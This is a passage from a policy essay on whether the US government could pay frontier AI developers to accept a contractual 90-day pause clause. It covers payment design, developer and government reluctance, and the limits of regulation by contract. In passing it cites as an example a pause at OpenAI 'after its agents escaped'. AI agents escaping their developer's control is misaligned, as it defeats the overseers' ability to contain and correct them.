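The government could also offer developers that sign something more valuable than a retainer, such as preference for large federal contracts or for land and electricity at federal sites. Land and power would probably interest a developer more than another prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling. Airlines have a similar arrangement under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. They promise to provide aircraft to the military in an emergency, and in return they get access to the Pentagon's peacetime passenger and cargo business. The military also pays them for any emergency flights. The Pentagon has activated the fleet only three times, most recently for the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan.

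### Why it might refuse

Current federal contracts are worth far too little to persuade a leading developer to give the government power over its private research. The developer could stop selling to the government instead, if it were willing to lose the prestige and the chance of larger contracts later.

The developer would worry more about losing its lead, which the payment would not cover. Even much milder measures have met resistance. When the administration ordered a voluntary review of new models before release in June 2026, Fortune (2026) suggested that a longer review period might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry. A 90-day pause would last three times as long as that review, and the developer couldn't keep working during the pause.

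A developer might also fear that officials would use the clause to punish it, a realistic worry since Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Narrow triggers and an outside evaluator would help, but a hostile administration could still choose the evaluator, interpret the thresholds strictly or delay payment. A developer would probably insist on approving the evaluator and on keeping the payment in an account that officials could not freeze.

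At present, the government may be the less willing party. In September, Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports. An administration that thinks the US lead over China is at stake is unlikely to pay for the right to slow American companies. It could still use a narrower clause to get one company's security fixed after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. A later administration might also want broader powers, and would find it easier to use a clause already in place.

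### Is a contract the right tool?

Tillipman's critique of regulation by contract applies strongly to a pause clause. She argues that the contracting system was never built to settle large public questions, and that its remedies often arrive months or years too late. She was writing about military uses of AI, where the company might want to stop the government, but a slow court case would be just as useless to a government trying to pause a company.

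The best reply is that a contract could be in force long before Congress passes a law, and would give lawmakers evidence about which triggers and tests work. The Accord leaves open turning its commitments into law. Tillipman also thinks technical controls may achieve what contract language can't, because they can prevent the forbidden conduct. For a pause, the company running the data center could agree to cut off the chips when it receives an order.

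A contract need not be secret either. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the government's confidential framework for reviewing frontier AI. The government could publish a standard pause clause and invite comments before anyone signed it. It could also make the clause expire after two or three years unless Congress acted. These steps would answer much of the complaint about a lack of public debate, but the clause would still be easier to change than a statute.

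A contract can't bind developers that refuse to sign it, including foreign developers with no interest in US government business. If the danger comes from AI progress in general, a few companies that haven't signed could make the pause pointless. But many dangers come from one company's model or security. A pause at OpenAI after its agents escaped would have been useful even if every competitor had kept working. The clause is therefore better suited to faults at a particular developer than to a worldwide slowdown, which would need laws and international agreements.

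The last objection is that the government would be paying companies to create danger. A company with expensive chips and few customers might welcome a paid pause, and so take less care to avoid one. To prevent this, a pause should always cost the developer money. Under the combined payment rule above, the developer would lose $82 million over 90 days, not counting any lost customers, and more if it had broken the safety rules. A leading developer would then have almost no reason to provoke a pause. A struggling one might, if it could collect the daily payment and also rent out its idle chips, so the agency should deduct any income the chips earn during the pause from the payment.
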